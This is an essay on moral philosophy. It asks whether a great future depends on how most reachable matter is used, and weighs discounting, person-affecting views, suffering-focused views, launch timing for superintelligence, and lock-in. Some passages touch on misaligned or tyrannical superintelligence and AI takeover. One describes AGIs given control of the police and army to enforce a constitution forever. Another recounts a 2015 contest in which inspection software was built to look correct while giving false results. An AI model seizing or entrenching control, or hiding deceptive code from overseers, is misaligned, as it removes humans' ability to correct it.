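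People who can design new minds could fill the galaxies with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call happiness machines, minds in constant bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist might be delighted, but someone who holds an objective list theory of well-being might think almost everything of value was missing. If people instead created rich lives full of striving, achievement and friendship, the hedonist might think that a huge amount of matter had been wasted when it could have supported more bliss.

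They would also have to decide how many lives to create. Suppose a given amount of energy can support either 1,000 lives with a welfare of 1 each, or ten lives with a welfare of 50 each. Someone who adds up welfare prefers the thousand lives, by 1,000 to 500. Someone who first subtracts a critical level of 2 from each life's welfare prefers the ten lives, by 480 to −1,000.

Digital minds raise further questions, even if all of them are happy. If death is bad in itself, switching them off after each task could be an enormous disaster. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. But if they had full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human voters and take control of society. If distinctively human values were lost as a result, some people would think nearly everything worthwhile had been lost.

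These disagreements affect what people would do with the stars. Sandberg's *What kinds of grand futures are there?* lists several goals a civilisation might have. People who wanted to maximise happiness might race to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most happiness for the resources used. People who most valued deep thought might move whole galaxies together to build permanent clusters of computers. Gardeners, who want to protect living worlds, might carry out vast engineering projects to support Earth's biosphere without settling space at all.

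### Leaving matter alone

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on some environmentalist views, settling other star systems might be a catastrophe no matter how people divided them, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaced would say that such a reserve wastes most of the value we could create.

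Leaving matter alone is also a way of using it, because someone has to make that decision and enforce it against anyone who wants to send out probes. By Ord's figures, other groups of galaxies stay within reach for roughly 150 billion years, so guards would have to protect them for that long. The Milky Way would need protection for as long as anyone could travel through it.

Someone who wants reachable matter kept as a reserve would see the ban in Earthly Utopia as its best feature, because it would protect nearly all of that matter. By that person's standard, Earthly Utopia could be close to optimal, and a civilisation that filled the galaxies with happy people could be close to the worst outcome. Stein-Perlman reaches the opposite verdict, but this view still supports his claim that whether a future is great depends on how most matter is used.

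The claim is less useful for comparing futures in which nobody leaves the Solar System. They all protect the distant galaxies equally well, so they differ in value only because of what happens within the Solar System. Extinction would protect those galaxies too, if nobody else settled them. On this view, extinction might therefore be almost as good as the best feasible future, so Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale fits the view badly.

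### When suffering matters most

People with suffering-focused views, who give special priority to preventing suffering, may also reject settlement. Suppose a civilisation turns a share *s* of its matter into suffering and the rest into equally intense happiness, and that suffering counts *w* times as much. If value is linear, using the matter is better than leaving it empty only when

*s* < 1/(1 + *w*)

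If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the civilisation can turn up to 9 per cent of its matter into suffering before an empty universe would be better. If suffering counts a thousand times as much, the limit is 0.1 per cent. Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they think any settlement that adds suffering without preventing more elsewhere makes things worse.

Fat tails make settlement look more dangerous, because a few extremely bad experiences could outweigh many mild ones. The designers of some pain scales think pain varies this much. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe an index of insect stings in which each number stands for ten times as much pain as the one before. By its author's reckoning, one bullet ant sting is as bad as a hundred honey bee stings. The index is based on one man's own experience, and it doesn't show how much worse a designed mind could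 feel.

Scale matters as much to people with these views as it does to Stein-Perlman. If everyone stayed in the solar system, they could fill at most one star system with suffering. If they settled 10²¹ systems and only a billionth of what they did caused suffering, they would create a trillion systems' worth.

Leaving distant matter alone isn't always the best way to reduce suffering, though. Sandberg's list of good futures includes one in which humanity helps all suffering beings in the universe. If there are animals in pain on other planets, a reserve would protect the conditions that hurt them. Gardeners who spread wild ecosystems to new planets might spread the same kind of pain. Someone who cares only about suffering might therefore want to send probes to every star to relieve any suffering they find and otherwise leave the place empty.

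## Views that favour the present, existing people or our own kind

On Stein-Perlman's account, a future's greatness depends mostly on the welfare of beings who will live very far away and far in the future, and who will exist only if somebody creates them. People who give such welfare less or no weight can accept everything he says about the number of stars and still reject his conclusion. How much of it they must reject depends on whether they discount welfare by date, care only about existing people, or favour their own community.

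### Counting later welfare for less

Pure time discounting gives a benefit less weight solely because it comes later. People have other reasons to prefer earlier benefits, such as the risk that later ones never arrive. A steady yearly risk that civilisation ends would affect the calculation in the same way as a discount rate, but it would change what we expect to happen, not how much we care about it.

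If we discount future welfare at a rate of *r* a year, we multiply welfare *t* years from now by e^(−*rt*). At 1 per cent, one death today is as bad as 22,000 deaths a thousand years from now, or 485 million deaths two thousand years from now.

Results like these lead most moral philosophers to set the rate at zero. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared it to discounting by distance. We may be less sure of our effects on distant places, but nobody concludes that a death matters less the farther away it is, and Parfit thought it doesn't matter less for being later either. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley also hold, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that an event's moral importance doesn't depend on when it happens.

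Economists are more divided. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite a survey of specialists in which only 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate. They concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their own argument that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's decisions.

Kenneth Arrow gave one of the better arguments for a positive rate. If every generation counts equally and investments keep earning returns, whatever we save can benefit a vast number of later people, so we might have to save nearly everything we earn. Arrow thought one generation couldn't be morally required to give up so much. Parfit's reply to this kind of argument was that it supports a limit on how much we must sacrifice, but doesn't show that later people's welfare is worth less. Suppose we could prevent either one death now or a million deaths in two thousand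 years, with the same small sacrifice. Neither choice would demand too much of us, but a rate of 1 per cent would still favour preventing the one death.

Others argue that people are impatient and that governments should respect their preferences. But people don't discount the future at a constant rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mentions a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50 per cent a minute. The argument also leaves out the preferences of everyone not yet born.

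### How much of the universe a discounter should care about

Suppose the discounters are right, and settlers leave today in every direction at the speed of light. Stars near the Sun have a density of about 0.004 per cubic light year, and we can assume that each star yields one unit of value a year once settlers reach it. After *t* years they have settled 0.004 × (4π/3)*t*³ stars. Discounted at rate *r*, the total value is

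∫ 0.004 × (4π/3) *t*³ e^(−*rt*) d*t* ≈ 0.1/*r*⁴, taken from now to the infinite future

One star that people use well from today onwards is worth 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, that is 100 units, while the settled stars are worth about 10 million, or 100,000 times as much. So even someone who discounts at 1 per cent has strong reason to care about stars other than the Sun.

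But nearly all of the discounted value comes from nearby stars. About 90 per cent comes from the 2.5 million stars within 530 light years, and 99.7 per cent from the 17 million within 1,000. For a star a billion light years away, the discount factor has more than four million zeros after the decimal point. Multiplying it by 10²¹, the number of reachable stars, removes only 21 of those zeros. The settled volume can grow no faster than the cube of time, so any exponential discount eventually outweighs its growth.

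Much lower discount rates are enough to exclude most reachable matter. If the stars in other galaxies were spread evenly through space at the average density that Gott and colleagues suggest, together they would count for more than the Milky Way only at rates below about one part in three million a year. Even one part in ten billion a year would be too high for Stein-Perlman's purposes. By Ord's figures, travellers near the speed of light need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within reach. At that discount rate, the last of those galaxies to be reached would count for only 5 per cent of its undiscounted value.

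Slower ships and a late start make a bigger difference to the comparison with Earth. The value of the settled stars is proportional to the cube of the ships' speed, and a delay of *D* years multiplies it by e^(−*rD*). The table shows the value of the settled stars as a multiple of the value of one star used from today.

| Speed of settlement | 1% a year, start now | 1% a year, start in 500 years | 3% a year, start now | 3% a year, start in 500 years |
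|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 100,000 | 680 | 3,700 | 0.001 |
| Half of light speed | 13,000 | 85 | 470 | 0.0001 |
| A tenth of light speed | 100 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.000001 |

If we discount at 1 per cent a year and settlement spreads at light speed, the Solar System would matter more than everything else only if settlement started more than 1,150 years from now. At 3 per cent, a delay of about 270 years would be enough. It therefore takes much less discounting to defeat the claim that greatness depends on *most* reachable matter than to defeat the claim that it depends on matter beyond the Solar System.

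Discounting also shortens the period that matters most. If the discount rate is 1 per cent a year and expansion starts immediately at light speed, 99 per cent of all the value arrives in the first thousand years. Only 2 per cent arrives in the first century, so the near future still counts for little, but a ten-year delay loses nearly a tenth of the total. Without discounting, the same delay would lose only the galaxies that move out of reach in that time, about 30 out of 20 billion.

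### People who already exist

A person-affecting view goes further than discounting, because it can give the welfare of a possible person no positive weight at all. On such a view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's well-known slogan, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A couple who choose not to have a child haven't deprived anyone of a happy life, and neither have we if we leave an empty galaxy unsettled. Greaves and MacAskill say that, in the spirit of this approach, even premature extinction is in itself at worst neutral, apart from its effects on the people who die.

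People who already exist could still benefit from distant matter. If 10²¹ stars were shared equally among eight billion people, each person would get more than 100 billion, roughly a galaxy's worth. Stein-Perlman's claim would still hold if each person's welfare rose in proportion to their share, but it's hard to see what one person could do with even a second star.

People alive today would also have to live long enough to receive distant resources. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives an average of 1,400 more years of life, compared with 40 now. In that time, someone could send for and receive only things within 700 light years, a region with about six million stars. Copying minds into computers, with regular backups, might allow much longer lives, but Bostrom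 leaves this out of his estimate.

On this view, a great use of superintelligence would give the people now alive very long and excellent lives, and it might need little more than the Solar System. Earthly Utopia could still fall short. If it gave today's people only their usual 40 years, however splendid, they would get a thirty-fifth of the time that Bostrom thinks possible. Nearly all of its ten billion years would go to people who don't exist yet, which on this view wouldn't make up for the shorter lives of those who do.

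### When to launch

Because people keep dying while they wait for superintelligence, Bostrom compares its development to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now, with a chance *x* that everyone dies at once, or never launch it. Launching raises average life expectancy if

1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

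This result concerns only an average. Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of immediate death for a 3 per cent chance of a very long life, and Bostrom notes that many would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His later models account for this caution and for the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and halves every year. Bostrom's formula for maximising life-years, without discounting, gives a best wait of about two and a half years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4 per cent. If the risk falls by only 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months, because too many people would die during a longer one.

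Someone who counted all future lives equally would wait far longer. If the only harm from delay were that some galaxies moved out of reach, the best wait would be about 30 years in the first case and 180 in the second. Both figures assume that safety research continues at the same pace and that nothing else goes wrong. A launch that is close to optimal for people now alive could therefore be reckless from the perspective of someone who cares about the whole future.

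Bostrom's more detailed models assume that researchers learn fastest once they have a working system to study. In these models, the best plan is often to move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the best wait. Discounting future years tends to lengthen it, because the main benefit is centuries of later life. But if life after the launch is also much better than life before it, discounting can shorten the wait instead.

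Some people think that 70 years make a full life and that later years add little. They would want to wait longer before launching superintelligence, since a failed launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan, which they value much more than the extra years a successful launch would give the old. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes largely from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

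In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly favours rushing, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations. Bostrom warns that his models don't support any particular policy. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

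### Choices that change who is born

The person-affecting view has a well-known difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Mogensen explains it in *Staking Our Future* with the case of Hiroko, who plans to have a child but has a mild infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, which we can assume makes a life somewhat worse. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Many people think Hiroko should wait, but waiting doesn't make anyone better off, because the blind child, whose life would have been worth living, would never exist.

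Major decisions about superintelligence would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different decision. Even a decision that left these people with lives barely worth living would not be worse for any of them.

Narrow person-affecting views accept this and treat outcomes with different people in them as impossible to compare. Greaves and MacAskill think that is reason enough to reject such views. Wide views avoid the problem by matching each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and comparing how well the two fare, even though they are different people. On a wide view, it would be better for Hiroko to wait.

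On a wide view, Earthly Utopia could be close to optimal. Its 10¹⁸ people have counterparts in a civilisation that fills the galaxies, and if the counterparts' lives are about as good, the additional people don't make the larger civilisation better. But suppose a vast population will settle the galaxies whatever we do, and we can affect only how good their lives are. Then everyone has a counterpart, and how good the outcome is depends almost entirely on how distant matter is used. Someone with a wide view therefore has little reason to settle the universe but overwhelming reason to make sure that any settlement goes well. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about misaligned or tyrannical superintelligence, which might also fill space with an enormous population. Even people who don't mind if humanity has no successors have reason to reduce that risk.

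Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that narrow views give implausible verdicts in one kind of case, and that wide views have problems when a choice comes in two stages. Suppose Hiroko decides this year whether to have the blind child, and next year whether to have a sighted one as well. She may have the first child, since its life would be good, and she may decline to have the second, since nobody has to create happy people. But the result is the same as if she had chosen the blind child over the sighted one, and people who hold a wide view usually think that choice is wrong. They must either allow her to reach this result in two steps while forbidding it in one, or say that she has to have a second child because of a decision she can no longer change.

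Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. In their view, more settlements can make the future worse but never better, so they have much the same reasons to fear settling space as people with suffering-focused views.

### Special concern for our own

People who favour their family, their country or humanity usually agree that strangers matter at least a little. This preserves most of Stein-Perlman's claim because the distant resources are so large. If someone gave each life in the Solar System a million times the weight of a life elsewhere, the other 10²¹ stars could still provide 10¹⁵ times as much weighted value as the Solar System.

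The same applies to people who favour their own species. Someone who gave digital minds no weight could still count the 10³⁵ biological lives in Bostrom's lower estimate, compared with 10¹⁸ in Earthly Utopia.

Concern that fades from one generation to the next is a greater threat. If it halves every 30 years, it works like a discount rate of 2.3 per cent, and distant galaxies count for practically nothing. But few people think their obligations to strangers fade to zero. Parfit argued that any discount based on special relationships should level off, because we owe something even to people with no connection to us. If our concern levelled off at a millionth of the weight we give our contemporaries, distant galaxies would again outweigh Earth by a huge margin. Greaves and MacAskill, citing earlier work by Mogensen, likewise doubt that plausible kinds of partiality discount the future steeply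 enough to defeat their argument.

Others accept that a future full of flourishing galaxies would be better, but deny that anyone has to bring it about. They may think that promoting value is only one duty among several, along with keeping promises, respecting rights and looking after those close to us. In his series, MacAskill allows for special obligations to people now alive, which he thinks generally favour preventing catastrophes over improving futures in which we survive.

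### Whether high stakes create a duty

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people with such duties should still usually choose what is best for the far future. They start from the principle that we ought to choose one of the best options if the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They claim that these conditions hold in some of today's most important decisions, such as where to give money or which career to choose.

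The principle fits many ordinary judgements. Most people reject Kant's view that we mustn't lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, governments can ask citizens to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. But Greaves and MacAskill don't think high stakes justify atrocities. They think the ban on them may be close to absolute, and that people can nearly always achieve similar long-term benefits by other means. For example, they suggest that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

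Whether the argument applies to superintelligence depends on what a great use would require of people now alive. A controller could reserve the entire Solar System for them and their descendants and devote everything else to whatever is most valuable. On a linear view, this would reduce the total value by at most one part in 10²¹, and people who favour their own community would give up almost nothing they could use. The argument is strong here because the stakes are enormous and the sacrifice is tiny. But if the best plan means risking everyone's life for a small chance of a vast future, it violates a serious constraint, and the principle no longer applies.

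Mogensen criticises an earlier, less guarded version of the principle, on which high stakes generally make constraints and personal priorities insignificant. He uses T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are. Yet with enough viewers, their total enjoyment could be worth more than sparing Jones the pain, so the stakes can be arbitrarily high without creating a duty to keep the match on.

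A defender of the principle could reply that rescuing Jones is the better outcome. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. Relieving many people of pain slightly milder than Jones's is better than relieving Jones. Relieving far more people of still milder pain is better again, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each step is an improvement, sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than rescuing Jones. Mogensen argues that duties, unlike values, needn't carry over along such a chain, so we may still have a duty to rescue Jones.

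But Mogensen doesn't think this example decides the question, because future people have much more at stake than an hour of football. Greaves and MacAskill had suggested that a project to improve the far future might offer each possible person only a tiny chance of a large benefit, and that tiny chances may be like trivial benefits, which would connect the two cases. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, since it would mean we ought to save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions of lives.

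Karri Heikkinen is more sympathetic to the objection. He argues that putting the far future first conflicts with moral views that don't simply add up small benefits to different people, and that its defenders would do better to argue against those views than to claim that the two are compatible. Greaves and MacAskill reply with examples such as voting and fighting in the Second World War, where one person's action gives any particular stranger only a tiny expected benefit but may still be a duty. They admit in a footnote that none of these examples involves abandoning many identified people we could save, as a choice between the present and the far future might.

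Mogensen's crucial case is that of Hiroko, who can conceive a blind child now or wait and conceive a sighted one. He accepts that it would be better for her to wait but doubts that she has to. She could permissibly have the blind child if it were the only one she could have, and she could permissibly have no child if the sighted child were the only one she could have. He argues that it would then be surprising if she were forbidden to have the blind child just because she could have a sighted one instead. Higher stakes don't obviously change this. If Hiroko faced the same choice a million times and could permissibly conceive without waiting each time, she could presumably decide in advance never to wait, and she would do nothing wrong even though the lost value would be a million times as great.

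Greaves and MacAskill reply that if governments have no duty to choose a future in which different people live better lives, it is hard to explain why they ought to act on climate change at all. Most of the expected harm from climate change falls on people not yet born, and any serious policy to reduce it will change who those people are.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a reply that doesn't depend on proving a duty. It argues that good people want to act well, not merely avoid wrongdoing, and that they can have decisive reasons to choose the best option even if nobody could blame them for choosing another. If Mogensen is right, the controller of a superintelligence might wrong nobody by choosing Earthly Utopia. But Mogensen's argument still allows us to call that outcome far worse, and the controller might have to give up almost nothing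 to spare the rest of the universe for something better.

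## Whether choices about superintelligence can settle the distant future

Even if nearly all possible value lies far away in space and time, people may have no reason to choose with that value in mind, because anything that would turn out the same under every option doesn't affect which option is best. Suppose one policy does 1 unit more good than another over the next century, and the distant future is worth 10²¹ units if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly. The second policy is better overall only if it raises the chance of a good distant future by more than one part in 10²¹. That is a very small increase, but a policy can't meet this requirement unless we can predict which way it will change the chance.

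In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues consider what someone who counts all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, might prioritize. The candidates include reducing the risk of extinction, settling space sooner, and improving welfare in the near term. Improving near-term welfare would be the right priority if the distant future will be the same whatever we do, or if we don't understand our effects on it well enough to be guided by them.

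Stein-Perlman has to reject both possibilities. He thinks superintelligence could let people lock in a narrow class of futures, which would change his imaginary observer's forecast far more than earlier events did. He says little about how lock-in would work, though others have described it in detail.

### How a future could become fixed

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adopts a definition of lock-in from *AGI and lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards. Stein-Perlman's observer would notice this kind of change. Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. It could be locked in to an endless cycle of booms and slumps, or its rulers could be free to change course and never want to.

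Past rulers couldn't determine the distant future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't leave behind institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can, might remove these limits.

Suppose a government wants to enforce a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places so no single disaster can destroy them all. Later systems may drift as they learn, so the government periodically loads an original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

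Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions could preserve a wide variety of goals and, with high probability, pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument is about what technology would allow, so it doesn't show that anyone will build such an institution or that the AGI would have the goals its builders intended.

Rulers could also preserve their values by living indefinitely, or by filling every important post with copies of their minds. If they could design the next generation, they might not need surveillance, because the population would sincerely support them. Ordinary people might also make their own values permanent. For example, a religious believer could edit their mind so that no evidence could weaken their faith.

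Rivals could still overthrow such a regime, unless it ruled the whole world. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far stronger than all others, because a small lead could grow very quickly. Lock-in could also happen without a single dominant power, if two states built AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, or if defence were so much easier than attack that everyone kept whatever they held.

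The first division of star systems could also last indefinitely if they are easy to defend. A rule of finders keepers would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Owners might trade later, but the result would still depend heavily on the starting shares. Launching the probes might take the energy from only hours of sunlight, so MacAskill thinks the division could come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. This mechanism bears most directly on Stein-Perlman's claim, since it could settle who controls most reachable matter before anyone has decided what to use it for.

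MacAskill also thinks that rulers could turn brief control into permanent control, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for ten years could use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. If it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has a 76 per cent chance of surviving the 27 periods needed to last a billion years. But if its risk of losing power stayed at the first decade's level of about 0.1 per cent a year, it would have only a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The argument therefore depends on whether holding power steadily reduces the risk of losing it.

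MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would be a very large change for one century, but two-thirds of the variance would remain. So even someone who accepts all the mechanisms he describes can think that later generations will have more influence over the distant future than we do.

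### Futures that nobody chooses

Lock-in of this kind requires someone to be in a position to choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines the possibility of an "evolutionary future", in which no one is in that position because competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

The rise of agriculture is a historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. No one decided that humanity should farm, and people at the time had no way to decide this together.

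Digital minds could go through a similar process much faster, because their owners could copy and modify them easily. Minds that worked harder, or were more afraid of failing, might replace the others. If consciousness gave no economic advantage, digital minds might eventually lose it. In space, settlers who spent resources on art or happiness might fall behind those who spent everything on reaching the next star.

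In such a future, nearly all the value would still depend on how most reachable matter was used, as Stein-Perlman says. But a government that carefully chose a great use of superintelligence might lose the matter to competitors before carrying out its plan.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that win in competition but that nobody wants. Independent powers could agree to restrain themselves, as countries did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so strong that groups could safely ignore their competitors, much as the people of the Andaman Islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them. If at least one of these is necessary, then

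P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Assadi doesn't supply numbers. If each condition has an even chance of failing, the product is 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent with equal chances, we would have to be about 79 per cent confident in each condition. Even then we would have only a lower bound, because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition.

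Assadi agrees that AGI might let people choose their future, for many of the reasons MacAskill gives, but is less confident that the necessary agreements would hold. States that build a machine to enforce a treaty have to trust its code. In a 2015 contest based on nuclear disarmament, programmers tried to write inspection software that looked correct but gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could take credit for dismantling weapons it still had. More advanced AI might make such tricks easier to detect or easier to hide.

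A world government would also have to last, because if it dissolved after a million years, competition could still shape nearly all of the future. The expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another, which might eventually make defence strong enough that a government is unnecessary. But that isolation will take tens of billions of years, and by then competition may have changed what the survivors value.

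These possibilities make early choices more important if people can bring about one of the three conditions before competition becomes too strong. If they can't, Stein-Perlman's question about the best use of superintelligence matters little in practice.

### How long influence would have to last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works out how quickly influence would have to fade for the distant future to stop mattering to a decision. He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

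Those benefits last until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived the first thousand years. For example, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take humanity's place.

If these events happen at a constant rate *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), the same factor as for a discount rate. Meanwhile the settled volume of space grows with the cube of time. The value of the research is

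*p* × ∫ (*E* + *S* × *n*(*t*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*, taken from a thousand years from now to the last stars' end

where *t* is counted from the start of that period, *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *E* is the yearly value of life on Earth, *S* is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of settled stars.

Tarsney deliberately chooses figures unfavorable to the research. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on survival for a thousand years, the chance of success would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars pays for two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that Earth provides 6 billion years of healthy life each year and each settled star provides 300 million. Settlement starts in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

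The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes. The last column, like the integral, starts a thousand years from now.

| Nullifying events per year | Value if people settle space | Value if they stay on Earth | Time until 99% of the value has arrived, with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 | 542 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 | 10,000 years |
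| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 | 1 million years |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5.9 | 100 billion years |

If people settle space, the research is the better choice as long as nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years, a risk of about 1.3 per cent a century. Tarsney thinks the true rate is plausibly, but not obviously, lower. If people never leave Earth, the rate has to be below once every 83 million years, which he considers extremely demanding.

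These thresholds depend heavily on *p*. Tarsney mentions another estimate by Benjamin Todd, which implies that a million dollars could raise the chance of survival by one in ten million. With that figure, the research would be the better choice at any rate below 6 per cent a year, even if nobody left Earth.

The controller of a superintelligence could have far more influence than a million dollars buys. Suppose the controller's choice changes the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and nullifying events happen once every thousand years. The benefits after the first thousand years would then equal everything Earth's people gain, by Tarsney's figures, in nearly 2,900 years. So the distant future can matter a great deal to this choice even if influence fades quickly.

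But in this example, 99 per cent of the benefit arrives within 10,000 years, when settlers have travelled only 1,000 light years. Even if nullifying events happened only once every 100,000 years, settlers would still be inside the Milky Way when nearly all the benefit had arrived. Stein-Perlman's claim concerns *most* reachable matter, and travellers near the speed of light need 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies. For influence to have an even chance of lasting that long, nullifying events would have to be rarer than one in 43 billion years. His claim about choice therefore requires nearly permanent lock-in, unlike the more modest claim that we should care about the next million years.

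### Being unsure how quickly influence fades

Nobody knows the true rate, and Tarsney argues that we should average the research's value over the possible rates instead of picking one. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that nullifying events happen once in a thousand years, and a 1 per cent chance that they happen once in a million. The average value of the research is then about 470,000 times that of the health programmes, and practically all of it comes from the unlikely case. Calculating the value from the average rate, which is close to once in a thousand years, would make the research almost worthless.

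Tarsney notes that the risk we should expect falls over time, because a civilisation that has lasted a million years probably faces a low rate of catastrophe. The far future therefore counts for more than it would if we knew the rate was high.

In a talk on the paper, Tarsney said that the argument for giving priority to the far future mostly survives, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. He thinks his own theory of when people may ignore small probabilities probably still requires them to choose the research, but he calls the case borderline.

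### If the danger never passes

Many people who worry about existential risk think we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is unusually high but will later fall. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against this view in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). If the risk stays high, the future we can expect is much shorter than the one that would be possible. Estimates that simply multiply people by years leave this out.

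Bostrom's figure of 10³⁵ lives assumes that people live on a vast number of planets for a billion years. If the whole civilisation faced a 1 per cent risk of destruction each century, it would survive about 99 more centuries on average, and the expected number of lives would fall to about 10³⁰. That number is still enormous, but it is an overestimate because the calculation assumes that all the planets are settled from the start.

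Continuing risk also makes it less valuable to survive the present century. Suppose each century that civilisation survives is worth 1 unit. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the future is 4 units, and removing all risk this century but none later would raise it to 5. If the risk is 1 per cent a century, the same change would raise it from 99 to 100. In both cases, making this century perfectly safe adds only the value of one century, even though the possible future is almost unlimited.

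Making this century safe adds far more value if the risk later falls. If the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, then one in a million per century after that, making this century safe adds about 160,000 units instead of one. Anyone who expects high risk today and still thinks survival is astronomically valuable therefore needs a good reason to believe the risk will fall a long way and stay low.

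Settling space might provide one. An asteroid or a supervolcano can't destroy a civilisation spread over many stars. But Tarsney points out that settlement gives much less protection against engineered diseases, war or hostile AI, and that people a century ago could hardly have imagined the dangers that now worry us most. New technology could bring new dangers again.

Lock-in might be a better reason, since a stable government with superintelligent advisers could watch for dangers and prevent people from creating new ones. If its hold on power became more secure over time, the rate of nullifying events could fall towards zero. But the same government could keep a bad future going just as reliably, so anyone who relies on lock-in to answer Thorstad has to care very much about what gets locked in.

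### Not knowing which way to push

Tarsney assumes that the research makes survival more likely. He notes that *p* could be negative, but that nobody would choose such research for the sake of survival unless they judged *p* to be positive. For many decisions about superintelligence, we may be unable to judge even whether they make survival more likely. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and it is the subject of Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) and Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2021).

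Some ignorance about the future isn't a problem. If we delay someone's journey by a minute, we may change which children are born, and one of their descendants may become a tyrant or prevent a war. But we have no more reason to expect one than the other, so we can reasonably treat these possibilities as cancelling out.

A treaty that divided control of superintelligence among several states would be harder to assess. It might prevent a dictatorship and lead to bargains that suit many moral views, but it might also start a competition that nobody could stop. We have no obvious way to weigh these specific reasons against each other.

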